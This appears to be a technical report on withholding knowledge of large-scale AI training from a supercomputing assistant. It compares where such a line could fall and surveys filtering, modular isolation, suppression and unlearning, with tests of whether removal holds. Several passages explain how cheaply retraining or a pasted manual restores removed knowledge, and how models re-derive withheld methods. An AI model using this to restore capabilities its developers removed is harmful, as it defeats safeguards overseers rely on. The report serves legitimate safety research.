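Before it answers, AskALCF looks up passages in a document library that includes NERSC's documentation. AI coding assistants can consult the same library, according to ALCF (2026). A model whose training data contained nothing about AI training could therefore still retrieve information about it when a user asked. Any line would have to cover the assistant's reference library as well as its training data.

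Some questions could belong to more than one field. One AskALCF sample question is about the best settings for oneCCL, a library that ALCF's *oneCCL* describes as implementing "communication patterns used in deep learning". A C++ program can call the library directly, so the user might be running a simulation.

### Twelve tasks

The table sorts the knowledge behind typical tasks into three kinds. Knowledge of training frameworks means knowing how to use software that handles communication and gradients for the user. Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2025) list what such software adds to MPI, including restarting failed workers and replacing many individual messages with a single command.

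| Task | Shared with training | Training frameworks | How models learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a job script | Schedulers, process placement | None | None |
| Debugging a hung MPI program | Order of messages and collectives | None | None |
| Porting old code to GPUs | Kernels, memory layout, data races | None | None |
| Diagnosing slow file access | Parallel file systems | None | None |
| Tuning a halo exchange | Overlap, message packing | None | None |
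| Choosing a checkpoint interval | Young–Daly formula | None | None |
| Distributing a Fourier transform | All-to-all exchange | None | None |
| Running a trained surrogate (a fast substitute for a simulation) | Kernels, low precision | Loading the model | Whether a new case resembles the training data |
| Training a graph-network surrogate | Mesh partition, halo exchange | Automatic gradients, gradient averaging | Learning rate, batch size |
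| Training a network inside a fluid solver | Halo exchange and its reverse | Automatic gradients, recomputation | Learning rate, errors that grow over time steps |
| Training a weather model | All-reduce, profiling | Data and tensor parallelism | Learning rate, batch size |
| Training a chemistry model | Checkpoints, all-reduce | Data parallelism, mixed precision | Model size, learning rate, loss spikes |

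The Fourier transform looks like a borderline case, because mixtures of experts depend on the same all-to-all exchange. Suppose 64 GPUs transform a cubic grid with 1,024 points on each side. Each GPU holds a slab 16 points thick and can transform it in two directions without any communication. For the third direction, it cuts the slab into 64 blocks, keeps one and sends each of the others to a different GPU. At 16 bytes per point, the slab occupies 268 megabytes, and the GPU sends 264 megabytes of it. In the mixture-of-experts example earlier, each GPU sent about 460 megabytes. The two exchanges are the same operation at similar sizes, so an assistant that can tune the transform can also do most of the tuning for the mixture-of-experts exchange.

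A graph-network surrogate is harder to classify. In *Scalable and Consistent Graph Neural Networks for Distributed Mesh-based Data-driven Modeling* (2024), Barwey, Patel and colleagues turned each point of a fluid solver's mesh into a node of a graph. Their network updates each node from its neighbours, much as a stencil does. They reused the solver's division of the mesh among processors and exchanged halo data at the boundaries. They ran the network on Frontier, with graphs of up to about a billion nodes. They required it to give the same result on many processors as on one, which is the usual check on a parallel simulation.

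Training such a network also means running the halo exchange backwards, which adds up the gradients of the copies sent in the forward exchange. Suppose a process sends copies of a value to two neighbours, and the loss rises by 0.1 for each unit added to one copy and by 0.4 for each unit added to the other. The original value then has a gradient of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Written as matrices, the backward exchange is the transpose of the forward one.

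*Diff-NekRS* (2026), which describes training a network inside a fluid solver, tests this with the identity

⟨Hu, z⟩ = ⟨u, Hᵀz⟩,

where H is the forward exchange, u the original values, z a set of test numbers for the copies, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. In the example, the left side is 3 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.4 and the right side is 3 × 0.5, and both equal 1.5. The tests ran on up to 1,020 processes. Engineers who optimize wing shapes have long written programs that run a flow solver's equations backwards, and those programs need the same transpose. The communication is therefore scientific computing, even though its purpose here is training. Choosing the learning rate still requires knowledge of how models learn.

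Some scientists train large models of their own, including in chemistry and weather forecasting. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes MIST, a family of chemistry models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, developed mostly at universities and national laboratories. The researchers used it to help screen 90 million candidate molecules for battery electrolytes in eight hours on eight GPUs. In NERSC's two-day course, *Deep Learning at Scale Training, March 3-4, 2025*, users built a weather forecasting model of the same type as a language model and spread its training over many nodes.

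### Withholding all machine learning

The widest line would exclude everything about machine learning. The assistant could still help with the first seven tasks in the table but would be nearly useless for the other five. For example, an aerodynamics group could not get help with a model like the one in *GLOBE* (2025), which predicts airflow and whose training sped up almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to 128.

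People who run supercomputers would lose something too. Pochelu, Cartiaux and Schleich (2026), in *What Artificial Intelligence can do for High-Performance Computing systems?*, reviewed 74 papers that use AI to improve the machines, for example by predicting how long jobs will take, scheduling them or detecting faults. Their search had found 823 papers that combined the two fields, and 91 percent of these were about using supercomputers for AI. A filter would therefore have to sort through a large mixed literature. The 91 percent figure doesn't show how much of supercomputing concerns AI, because the search terms required a mention of AI.

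A milder version would let the assistant run trained models but not train them. It could then help a chemist screen molecules with MIST, but not adapt MIST to a new property, which is one of the model's main attractions and sometimes takes only about 180 labelled examples.

A capable user could still build a good deal with this assistant. Science needs linear algebra, statistics and the chain rule, so the assistant's training would include them. Weather forecasters already fit the starting state of a forecast to observations by minimizing a sum of squared errors, computing the gradient by running the model's equations backwards. A user could write a neural network as a formula with unknown matrices and ask for the values that best fit some data. The assistant could derive the gradient, divide the matrices among processors and average the results. The first models would probably be poor, because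 the assistant's training would not cover the Adam optimizer or sensible starting values.

Defenders of this line could say that scientists should use a separate tool for machine learning and keep the assistant for everything else. This would work fairly well for MIST, whose training is a separate program, but badly for *Diff-NekRS*, where the solver and the training are one program and an error in either can spoil the result. Scientists can also easily turn to general-purpose models. The developers of *AstraAI* (2026), an assistant for HPC code, had access to leading ones through a service called the American Science Cloud. A scientist with that choice would have little reason to use a restricted assistant for mixed work.

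### Withholding only the training of large models

A narrower line would let scientists train small surrogates and withhold only the knowledge that large models require. That needs a threshold for "large", which could be set by total training arithmetic, usually estimated at six operations per parameter per token. The table assumes that a molecule takes 50 tokens. *AuroraGPT* describes language models that Argonne National Laboratory trains on its own supercomputer.

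| Model | Parameters | Training data | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIST, largest main version | 1.8 billion | 2 billion molecules | 1 × 10²¹ |
| AuroraGPT-2B | 2 billion | 7 trillion tokens | 8 × 10²² |
| AuroraGPT-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 8 × 10²² |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ |

A limit of 10²² operations would allow the chemists' work but exclude a national laboratory's language models. A limit of 10²⁴ would allow both but exclude Apertus. Both limits are easy to state, but they separate projects rather than the knowledge behind them.

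Small networks sometimes need the methods of large ones. NERSC's guide recommends tensor parallelism when the parameters or activations are too large for one GPU. On a mesh with a billion points, a layer that stores 32 numbers per point at 4 bytes each produces 128 gigabytes of activations, even if the network has only a few thousand parameters. *Deterministic and probabilistic neural surrogates of global hybrid-Vlasov simulations* (2026) describes a model of the plasma around the Earth on a grid of 670,000 points. The model's developers had to recompute activations, as engineers do with language models.

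Scientists can sometimes avoid the problem. *Domain-Decomposed Graph Neural Network Surrogate Modeling for Ice Sheets* (2025) divides an ice sheet into regions, trains a separate model for each and combines their predictions. But an assistant that could suggest only this approach would give worse advice.

A user who can train a small model can also make it bigger. ALCF's user guide gives a launch command for training a language model with ten layers, split two ways by tensor parallelism. Both numbers are settings in the command, and the user can raise them without learning anything new.

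Removing knowledge about scale would damage the help that large simulations need most. The better argument for this line is that size brings problems of its own, so an assistant that could not solve them would fail at large training runs, as intended. ALCF's PyTorch guide, for example, recommends special settings for runs on more than 16 nodes, partly to prevent hangs and crashes. But these settings configure the communication library, and a simulation on thousands of nodes can hang or crash in the same ways. The CSCS engineers also solved most of Apertus's problems with ordinary systems skills. The knowledge that only large models require is mostly about learning, such as whether a learning rate chosen on a small model still works on a large one.

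A computing centre could enforce a size limit more simply by refusing machine time to large training runs. That would not restrict what the assistant knows, but it would work only on the centre's own machines.

### Withholding judgement about how models learn

The narrowest line would leave the training frameworks in place and withhold advice on batch sizes, learning rates, loss spikes and outer optimizers. This would not hinder the first seven tasks in the table, but scientists who train models would lose advice they now get from their computing centres.

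Ordinary HPC teaching mixes advice on learning with advice on communication. Slides from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF, 2025) explain how to group gradients into fewer messages and warn that large batches can harm learning. A filter on AI training knowledge would have to delete the warning and keep the advice on messages.

Some of the advice is also rough. Argonne National Laboratory teaches that it is common to multiply the learning rate by the square root of the number of workers, while RWTH Aachen (2026) tells students to raise it in proportion to the batch size. If 64 workers each keep the original batch size, the first rule multiplies the rate by 8 and the second by 64. *Distributed Training*, an older NERSC guide by Shao, Lee and colleagues, mentions both rules and suggests keeping the batch size below the square root of the number of training examples. For 100 billion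 tokens in sequences of 4,096, that allows about 4,900 sequences per batch, whereas the formula fitted to language models gave 512. An assistant without such rules would lose less than one might expect from how many there are, because a scientist has to test the settings anyway.

Testing can replace a lot of judgement. Wadell and colleagues looked for the model size and amount of data that would make the best use of their computing budget. The usual method trains many models and tunes the settings again at each size. They instead fitted a formula with penalty terms for badly chosen settings, so they could also learn from imperfect runs. They estimate that this saved 10 petaflop-days, about 90 percent of the computing needed for the usual search. That is about 600 hours on an H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed. For a model of MIST's size, a team without this expertise would use a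 few hundred more GPU-hours, provided it knew which settings to search. NERSC's *Overview* recommends tools that automate such searches.

The search takes more compute for larger models, but so does the training. Comparing four learning rates on the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model for 30 billion tokens each would take about 48,000 GPU-hours, less than 1 percent of the original run.

Users can also skip the search by copying a recipe. PyTorch reports that engineers trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 design with about 2,000 processes on the Aurora supercomputer, using unchanged settings from TorchTitan, a public training library. Wadell and colleagues have also published MIST's training recipes.

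An assistant able to follow such a recipe can already train a large model, and critics could fairly object that the restriction was supposed to prevent this. But a copied recipe mostly reproduces existing models, and self-improvement requires better ones. Withholding judgement would make building better models slower and more expensive, but it would not stop an assistant with plenty of computing time, which could try many changes and keep whatever worked.

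This line would hinder scientists less than the others, though how much depends on what is withheld. Most scientists train within one machine and have no use for outer optimizers, so withholding those would matter least. Withholding advice on batch size would do the most harm, because anyone who moves a surrogate model from one GPU to sixty-four needs it.

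## Removing the knowledge by filtering, isolation or unlearning

A developer who has chosen what knowledge to withhold can keep text containing it out of the training data, confine what the model learns from that text to a removable part of the network, or try to erase the knowledge from a finished model. Each method needs a forget set, which is material containing the knowledge the model should lack, and a retain set, which is material containing the knowledge it should keep. Nobody appears to have published a study of removing knowledge of training engineering from a model, so the evidence comes from other subjects, mostly biology and medicine.

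### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on subjects related to biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model read 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects and listed their key terms. Documents in the training data with at least two of these terms went on to the second stage. The others, about 92 percent, stayed in.
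2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read each flagged document and decided whether to remove it.

Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training data and 9.4 percent of those in a smaller set used in the last phase. The resulting model scored at chance on questions about the unwanted subjects when it had to rate each answer separately, and it matched the unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

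The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on the kind of text it had removed. They resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards. That is only about 0.06 percent of the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text.

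O'Brien and colleagues expected the text to be the greater obstacle, because the collection they used had cost over $200,000 to make, including its test questions. Text on training engineering is much easier to get, since anyone can download PyTorch's manuals and Megatron-LM's source code. If 300 million tokens were enough to restore the knowledge in an assistant with 70 billion parameters, the retraining would take about 90 GPU-hours on H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed, and cost roughly $350 at $4 per GPU-hour. This retraining requires access to the model's weights, so filtering protects better if a computing centre runs the assistant as a service and keeps the weights private.

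Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment, on models that predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected other proteins. Retraining the largest model restored its performance for at most about $80. The filtered models also learned something about viruses indirectly. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved at predicting the effects of viral mutations 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones, although that estimate is rough. The filtered data still contained close relatives of some viral proteins. A model would probably learn a good deal about AI training from supercomputing text in the same way.

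O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. Results about critical batch sizes or 4-bit training fit that description, but the all-reduce doesn't, because a lot of ordinary HPC text explains it.

### Filtering individual tokens

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole page. In the Oak Ridge slides, a token filter could hide the warning about large batches and leave the advice on grouping messages.

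Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from a model's training and keep biology. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took an existing language model and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. They selected about 600 medical features.
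2. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the marks to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, so that whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" would count.
3. They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, since running the original model over the whole corpus would have cost too much.
4. During training, the new model either read the medical tokens without learning to predict them or saw a placeholder instead. The placeholder worked better.

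Rathi and Radford measured the effect by calculating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, it was one 7,000th of the computation spent on the filtered model. With document filtering, it was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology and did not get noticeably worse in other sciences. The 7,000-fold figure describes how poorly the model predicts medical text at the end of training, not how much longer it would take to teach it medicine afterwards.

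When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A poor classifier could still work if they set it to remove anything doubtful, but the models then also got worse at other subjects. A classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse than one trained on labels for individual tokens, so a developer could start by sorting documents about training from documents about simulation.

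### Isolating the knowledge in removable modules

With isolation, the model does learn the restricted subject, but mostly in a part that the developer can delete. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their version GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer for each restricted subject. Training then depends on the text:

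1. For a batch of general text, the program updates the main network. In a fifth of these batches it also switches on one module at random, so the main network learns to work with or without the modules.
2. For a batch on a restricted subject, the main network and that subject's module make the prediction together. The program always updates the module but updates the main network only half the time.
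3. After training, the developer deletes the module, or leaves it on for users who are allowed the knowledge.

The team tested this on a model with 800 million parameters, using 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million for each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp, an old programming language, stood in for specialized code and is the closest published case to removing training code. Switching off modules removed the subjects about as well as filtering did, and the model remained nearly as good at general text.

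But Lisp is much easier to separate from general code than training code is, because it has its own syntax and the team could filter it out by language. Filtering by language wouldn't separate training scripts from many simulation scripts, since both are written in Python.

Another test is more relevant to training engineering, where many labels would be missing or wrong. Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of its training an ordinary model would have completed when it predicted the subject equally well. When half of the labels were missing, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, and filtering scored 0.85. GRAM probably did better because a module that has already specialized in a subject also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. But a model that predicts a subject as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through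 training is still far from ignorant of it.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that suits mixed material well. It reserves some of the network's existing neurons for the restricted subject and sorts the training text into restricted, general and uncertain. Uncertain text can update the whole network. In a test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method separated biology from other subjects better than filtering did, but training needed about 6 percent more computation to reach the same general quality. A developer could put documents that mix simulation and training into the uncertain group, but the reserved neurons might then also learn some HPC knowledge, which the developer would delete along with the restricted knowledge.

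Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will.

### Suppressing a subject during training

After filtering, the developer can use the removed documents as negative examples. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, first remove the documents most closely related to medicine, up to 20 percent of all tokens. They train normally on the rest, but after every 50 steps they take one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. This step changes the parameters to make the model worse at predicting that text.

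With 1 billion parameters, the suppressed model took 2.09 million tokens of medical text to reach the level of an unfiltered one, about 20 times as many as the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. At 113 million parameters, it had taken only three times as many. But 2 million tokens is about a hundredth of one percent of the larger model's training data, so anyone with the weights could still undo the suppression with little training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models took far more tokens to retrain, but they were larger, and the team judged them by exam questions instead of by how well they predicted text.

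Suppression harms neighbouring subjects most. DETER raised the loss on biology questions by 0.59 and on general questions by 0.16, compared with 0.44 and 0.03 for filtering alone. For training engineering, the neighbouring subject is HPC, which uses much the same vocabulary. Gradient ascent on a page about averaging gradients with an all-reduce could easily make the assistant worse at explaining an all-reduce in a fluid solver. A developer who tried this would do better to choose negative examples only about learning rates and loss spikes.

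### Unlearning after training

Unlearning needs no new training run, which makes it much cheaper than the other methods. Most versions adjust a finished model to minimize

A(forget set) + R(retain set),

where A falls as the model gets worse on the forget set and R rises as it gets worse on the retain set. One simple choice, called gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Another, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern when it reads text from the forget set, and tries to leave the activity unchanged for other text.

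Unlearned knowledge usually comes back quickly when a model is retrained. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, retraining on about half a million tokens mostly reversed an unlearning method that had seemed to work. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which retraining on even a small amount of harmless, unrelated text brought the knowledge back.

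Three studies compared other methods with RMU. The table shows how many tokens of retraining each method withstood, as a multiple of the number RMU withstood in the same study.

| Study | Method | Multiple of RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Document filtering | 1.5 |
| | Token filtering | 13 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Filtering out biology articles | 6.5 |
| | Isolation | 7 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Document filtering | 0.7 |
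| | Token filtering | 1.5 |
| | Filtering with suppression | 14 |

The two results for token filtering differ widely, partly because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model whose data they had already filtered. Choosing between filtering methods based on any one of these studies would be unwise.

Unlearning, unlike filtering, can stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal response to text on the unwanted subject, kept models from using a passage on that subject in the prompt. In a scientific assistant, circuit breaking would have to react to text about summing arrays across GPUs, so it could also stop the assistant from helping a user who pastes in part of the NCCL manual to repair a simulation. No defence in the study held up when the model was both retrained and given a relevant passage.

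The closest study to unlearning a training framework is *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), in which Liu, He and colleagues tried to stop three small code models from using outdated function calls in eight Python libraries, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and SciPy. They took functions from public repositories, cut each one off just before the relevant call, and had the model complete it five times. An example went into the forget set only if the model used the old call at least once. Of the eight methods tested, those that suppressed the old calls most strongly also made the models less likely to use the replacements and other calls they had used before. Gradient difference best balanced suppressing the old calls with preserving the others.

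Liu and colleagues wanted the models to find other solutions. For example, a model that no longer uses PyTorch's norm function to check whether an object has reached its goal may compare coordinates instead. The same flexibility would defeat an attempt to withhold knowledge of large-scale training, because a model that had forgotten the name of the all-reduce call could still combine a reduce-scatter with an all-gather.

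### Filtering the corpus of a scientific assistant

Suppose the training data contain 10 trillion tokens, including 5 billion about training engineering and 100 billion about HPC. A classifier that finds 95 percent of the text on training engineering and wrongly flags 5 percent of the HPC text would remove 4.75 billion tokens about training engineering and 5 billion about HPC. Slightly more than half of what it removed would be material the assistant needs, and 250 million tokens about training engineering would remain. Real classifiers for difficult subjects are about as accurate. Shilov and colleagues report that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier found 98 percent of its target material, only 44 percent of what it flagged was target material.

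A developer can make the classifier stricter or more lenient. The false-alarm rates in this table are guesses about how the trade-off might look.

| Target text found | HPC text wrongly flagged | Target tokens left | HPC tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 95% | 5% | 250 million | 5 billion |
| 99% | 20% | 50 million | 20 billion |

The calculation leaves out the other 9.9 trillion tokens. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of those, it would remove another 9.9 billion, more than the rest of the removed text. A keyword stage like O'Brien and colleagues' would prevent many of these errors, because most documents would never reach the classifier.

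The 5 percent of HPC text lost to false alarms would not be spread evenly. A classifier is most likely to mistake HPC text for text about AI training when the text discusses GPU clusters. If 10 billion of the HPC tokens are of this kind and contain all the false alarms, the assistant loses half of them and almost nothing about weather models or Fortran. The text about AI training that the classifier misses would also be the part that most resembles HPC text, such as manuals for communication libraries and guides to launching large jobs. That may be the most useful part for running a training cluster.

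It is hard to say how much a model would learn from the remaining 250 million tokens. Roland and colleagues needed only 40 million to teach their model each restricted subject, but those made up one token in 400, while the remaining tokens here would make up one in 40,000. A developer could estimate how much a model would learn by training small models on data with different amounts of the target text left in.

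### Labelling code that serves both fields

O'Brien and colleagues could start with a list of keywords because words such as "pathogen" are rare outside biology. The engineering of AI training has few such words. In simulation, "gradient" may refer to pressure, "batch" to a queue of jobs, and "layer" to the air next to a wing. "Kernel" and "checkpoint" mean almost the same in both fields. A useful list would need narrower terms, such as "AdamW", "pipeline bubble" or "tokens per second".

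A program's libraries are not a reliable sign either. FESOM2-JAX, the ocean model from the first section, uses a library that AI developers also use for training, and the fluid code IB-Flows uses NCCL.

Repositories that contain both kinds of code are even harder to filter. One might have 200 files, of which 90 belong to a fluid solver, 50 train a neural network inside it, and 60 start jobs, exchange data and save checkpoints for both. Removing the whole repository would lose 150 files that a scientific assistant should learn from, while removing only the 50 training files would leave the 60 shared ones, which contain much of the cluster code that a training run needs.

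Labelling individual lines of code doesn't solve this. A function that sums an array across processes works the same way whether the array holds a model's gradients or a solver's errors, and sometimes the only difference in the code is a variable name. A token filter could hide the name, but the model would still learn the function. The most workable rule is probably to mark code only if it depends on how models learn, such as an optimizer or a learning-rate schedule, and to leave the shared files unmarked. This is the narrowest of the boundaries described in the previous section.

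### Generating a forget set

Unlearning needs only a good sample of text on the subject, not labels for the whole corpus. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, had a language model write the sample given only the subject's name. The model listed 10 subfields and wrote 20 key points on each for each of four kinds of reader, from schoolchildren to doctoral students. It then turned each of the 800 points into five short textbook chapters. The forget set was the 20,000 longest sentences.

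With RMU, this set reduced one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on biosecurity questions from 67.5 to 30.9 percent, the same as a set assembled by experts. Guessing would give 25 percent. For another model, the generated set reduced accuracy only from 71 to 49 percent, while the experts' set reduced it to 28 percent.

Unlearning methods differed greatly in how much they affected neighbouring subjects. Two methods that used a generated cybersecurity dataset both reduced the first model's score on hazardous questions to nearly the level of guessing. Its score on an ordinary computer-security exam fell from 66 to 65 percent with RMU, but to 27 percent with the other method.

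For training engineering, the simplest version of this recipe would go wrong, because a chapter on data parallelism has to explain the all-reduce. The forget set would then contain the knowledge that the retain set is supposed to protect. A developer could adapt the recipe like this:

1. List subfields from the chosen line, such as critical batch sizes, outer optimizers and loss spikes.
2. For each chapter, generate a twin that uses the same communication or numerical method in a simulation. The twin of a chapter on averaging gradients could explain how to add up the energy of a simulated gas.
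3. Put the training chapters in the forget set and their twins in the retain set, so that unlearning concentrates on the difference between them.
4. As Liu and colleagues did, test the model on each point first and drop the points it doesn't know.

In the example, the difference between the twins is mainly the fact that copies of a model must average their gradients, which a user can supply in one sentence. For loss spikes, the difference is larger, because some of what engineers know about them comes only from training runs.

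### When the subjects overlap

Roland and colleagues warn that when an unwanted capability overlaps substantially with a wanted one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise says it is an open question whether filtering can limit capabilities as closely connected as attacking and defending computer systems. It also cites a case where filtering did not work in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

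Unlearning runs into the same difficulty by definition, because an unlearned model should behave as if it had never seen the forget set. *Position* (2026) points out that if the forget set contributed to some other skill, the model should lose that contribution too. Some scientists now learn about GPU communication from training libraries, and a scientific assistant would do the same. Fully unlearning those libraries would make it a worse HPC programmer, while a method that preserved the skill would leave part of what the developer wanted to remove. Barez and colleagues add that a model can rebuild a lost capability by combining harmless knowledge it kept.

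How much the overlap limits filtering depends on the task. For collectives, kernels and checkpoints, the overlap is nearly complete, and better classifiers would not help because the retained text would still teach the same methods. For learning rates, low-precision training and DiLoCo's settings, the overlap is small enough that filtering has a fair chance of working. Rathi and Radford separated medicine from biology fairly well, although those fields also overlap.

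A first experiment would take little compute. A developer could train one small model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then compare how well they predict unseen text about AI training and about simulation. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 85 GPU-hours on H100s at 40 percent of peak speed. Models this small write poor parallel programs, so the comparison would provide little evidence about practical skill. It would probably also understate the effect of filtering on a large model, because the effect grew with model size in medicine, in viral proteins and in Roland and colleagues' average for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp.

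## Testing whether the knowledge is gone and supercomputing skill remains

A developer who says that a scientific assistant no longer knows how to train large models is claiming both that it can't do training engineering and that it is still good at supercomputing. An outside tester has to check both claims, because the first would be true of any incompetent model.

Most of the tests need a comparison model, ideally a twin with the same design and training except that its data include the withheld text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a twin built for talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model trained only on English text from before 1931. The twin was trained on modern web pages, so the two models also differed in the quality of their text. In a separate experiment, scanning errors made training on machine-scanned text only 30 percent as efficient as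 training on human transcriptions. The twins should therefore differ only in the withheld material.

Nobody has set standard pass marks, so those in the table are proposals. They suit a developer who claims to have withheld everything about training large models. If the developer withheld only judgement about how models learn, an AI could write a correct training program and still pass, but it would fail if it trained a model well.

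| Test | Sample task | Pass mark | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | What happens to the loss after a fixed number of tokens if the batch keeps growing? | A score no better than guessing | Restricted text got past the filter |
| Training loop, no documentation | Make a one-GPU training program run on four GPUs | No success in 300 attempts | The assistant remembers the method or can derive it |
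| Training loop, with a manual | The same, with a training framework's manual in the prompt | No success in 300 attempts | Anyone with the manual can restore the skill |
| Retraining | Train on the withheld subject until the assistant matches its twin on the direct questions | At least 80 percent of the tokens needed by a model that never saw the subject | The developer hid the knowledge without removing it |
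| Matched HPC tasks | A stencil code, a distributed solver and a GPU kernel | At most 5 percentage points below the twin on each type | The removal also took skills that scientists need |

### Direct questions

Asking a model direct questions takes little effort and is a good way to find knowledge that filtering missed. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents that seemed to date from after 1930, yet the model talkie could still give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

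Multiple-choice questions can exaggerate what a model knows. On the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46 percent, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also tried showing the model 16 solved examples first, which can bring out knowledge that doesn't appear when the model sees only the question. On 400 four-answer questions, a model that guesses will score between 21 and 29 percent about 95 percent of the time, so a score of 35 percent would be good evidence of a leak.

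A model can pass this test and still have the skill. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to stop three small models from describing 20 classic algorithms, one at a time. They then gave the models programming problems that required those algorithms. One was Kadane's algorithm, which finds, in a single pass, the stretch of a list with the largest sum. After one model unlearned Kadane's algorithm, none of its answers to direct questions revealed anything about it, but the model still solved the problems that required it in 96 percent of attempts.

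### Building a training loop without documentation

In this test, the assistant gets the formula for a small network, a dataset and a working program for one GPU, and must write a version for four GPUs. The tester compares its gradients with those of the original program, and its final loss with that of a version written by a specialist. The machine must not contain documentation. An installed copy of PyTorch includes help text and source code, so the tester should provide only MPI and a library for array calculations.

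The test needs many attempts because even rare successes are useful to someone who can check the result. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, one model rediscovered Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor in 2 of 128 attempts. At that rate, a tester who stopped after ten attempts would probably see no successes, but a user who let the assistant try 100 times would have about an 80 percent chance of getting at least one working program. If 300 attempts all fail, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below 1 percent.

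The assistant should also get feedback. Without it, the models in the same study wrote shorter answers after each failure and sometimes gave up. One model solved 20.5 percent of the problems without feedback, 30.1 percent when it diagnosed its own failures and 36.6 percent when a stronger model diagnosed them.

Names also seem to help models recall methods. When Zhao and colleagues left the models' knowledge intact but blocked them from writing the algorithms' names, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points on average. A tester should therefore set the task both with and without terms such as "data parallelism".

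### Deriving what the developer withheld

An assistant that shows no knowledge of training in the first test but succeeds in the second may have worked out the method itself. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reconstructs a security exploit from basic programming concepts. They argue that a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, so removing some of them may not remove the capability.

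Zhao and colleagues found that, without hints, at least one of their models recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. The two models that reason at length before answering succeeded in 30 and 35 percent of attempts on average, and the third in 7 percent. Detailed hints raised the success rates to about 73 percent for the first two and 47 percent for the third. No model found Strassen's method, a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, without hints, but with detailed hints the best one succeeded in 88 percent of attempts. The unlearning may have left traces that helped the models, but it also lowered two of the three models' average scores on a general coding test. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters, and a larger assistant could do better.

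Models can also make inferences while they learn. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the distances from five cities, identified only by numbers, to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then state that one of the five was Paris and answer questions about its food, although no training document named it. In another task, it learned from a function's inputs and outputs and could then write down the function, though it failed on some functions. Smaller models were unreliable with complicated patterns, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. An assistant might similarly infer typical training settings from job scripts and log files that a filter missed.

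### From a sum over processors to data-parallel training

Data parallelism is far easier to derive than Strassen's method. A scientific assistant must know how to sum arrays across processors. It must also know how to fit a formula to data by minimizing the average error,

L(w) = (1/n) × (ℓ₁(w) + … + ℓₙ(w)),

where w holds the formula's unknown numbers and ℓᵢ is the error on example i. The rest follows:

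1. Moving w a short distance against the gradient lowers L, so the program needs ∇L.
2. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so ∇L = (1/n) × (∇ℓ₁ + … + ∇ℓₙ).
3. Each term depends only on w and one example. Every processor can therefore hold a copy of w and add up the terms for its own share of the data.
4. An all-reduce adds these partial sums and gives every processor the total.
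5. Every processor divides by n and makes the same update, w ← w − α∇L. The copies started out equal, so they stay equal.
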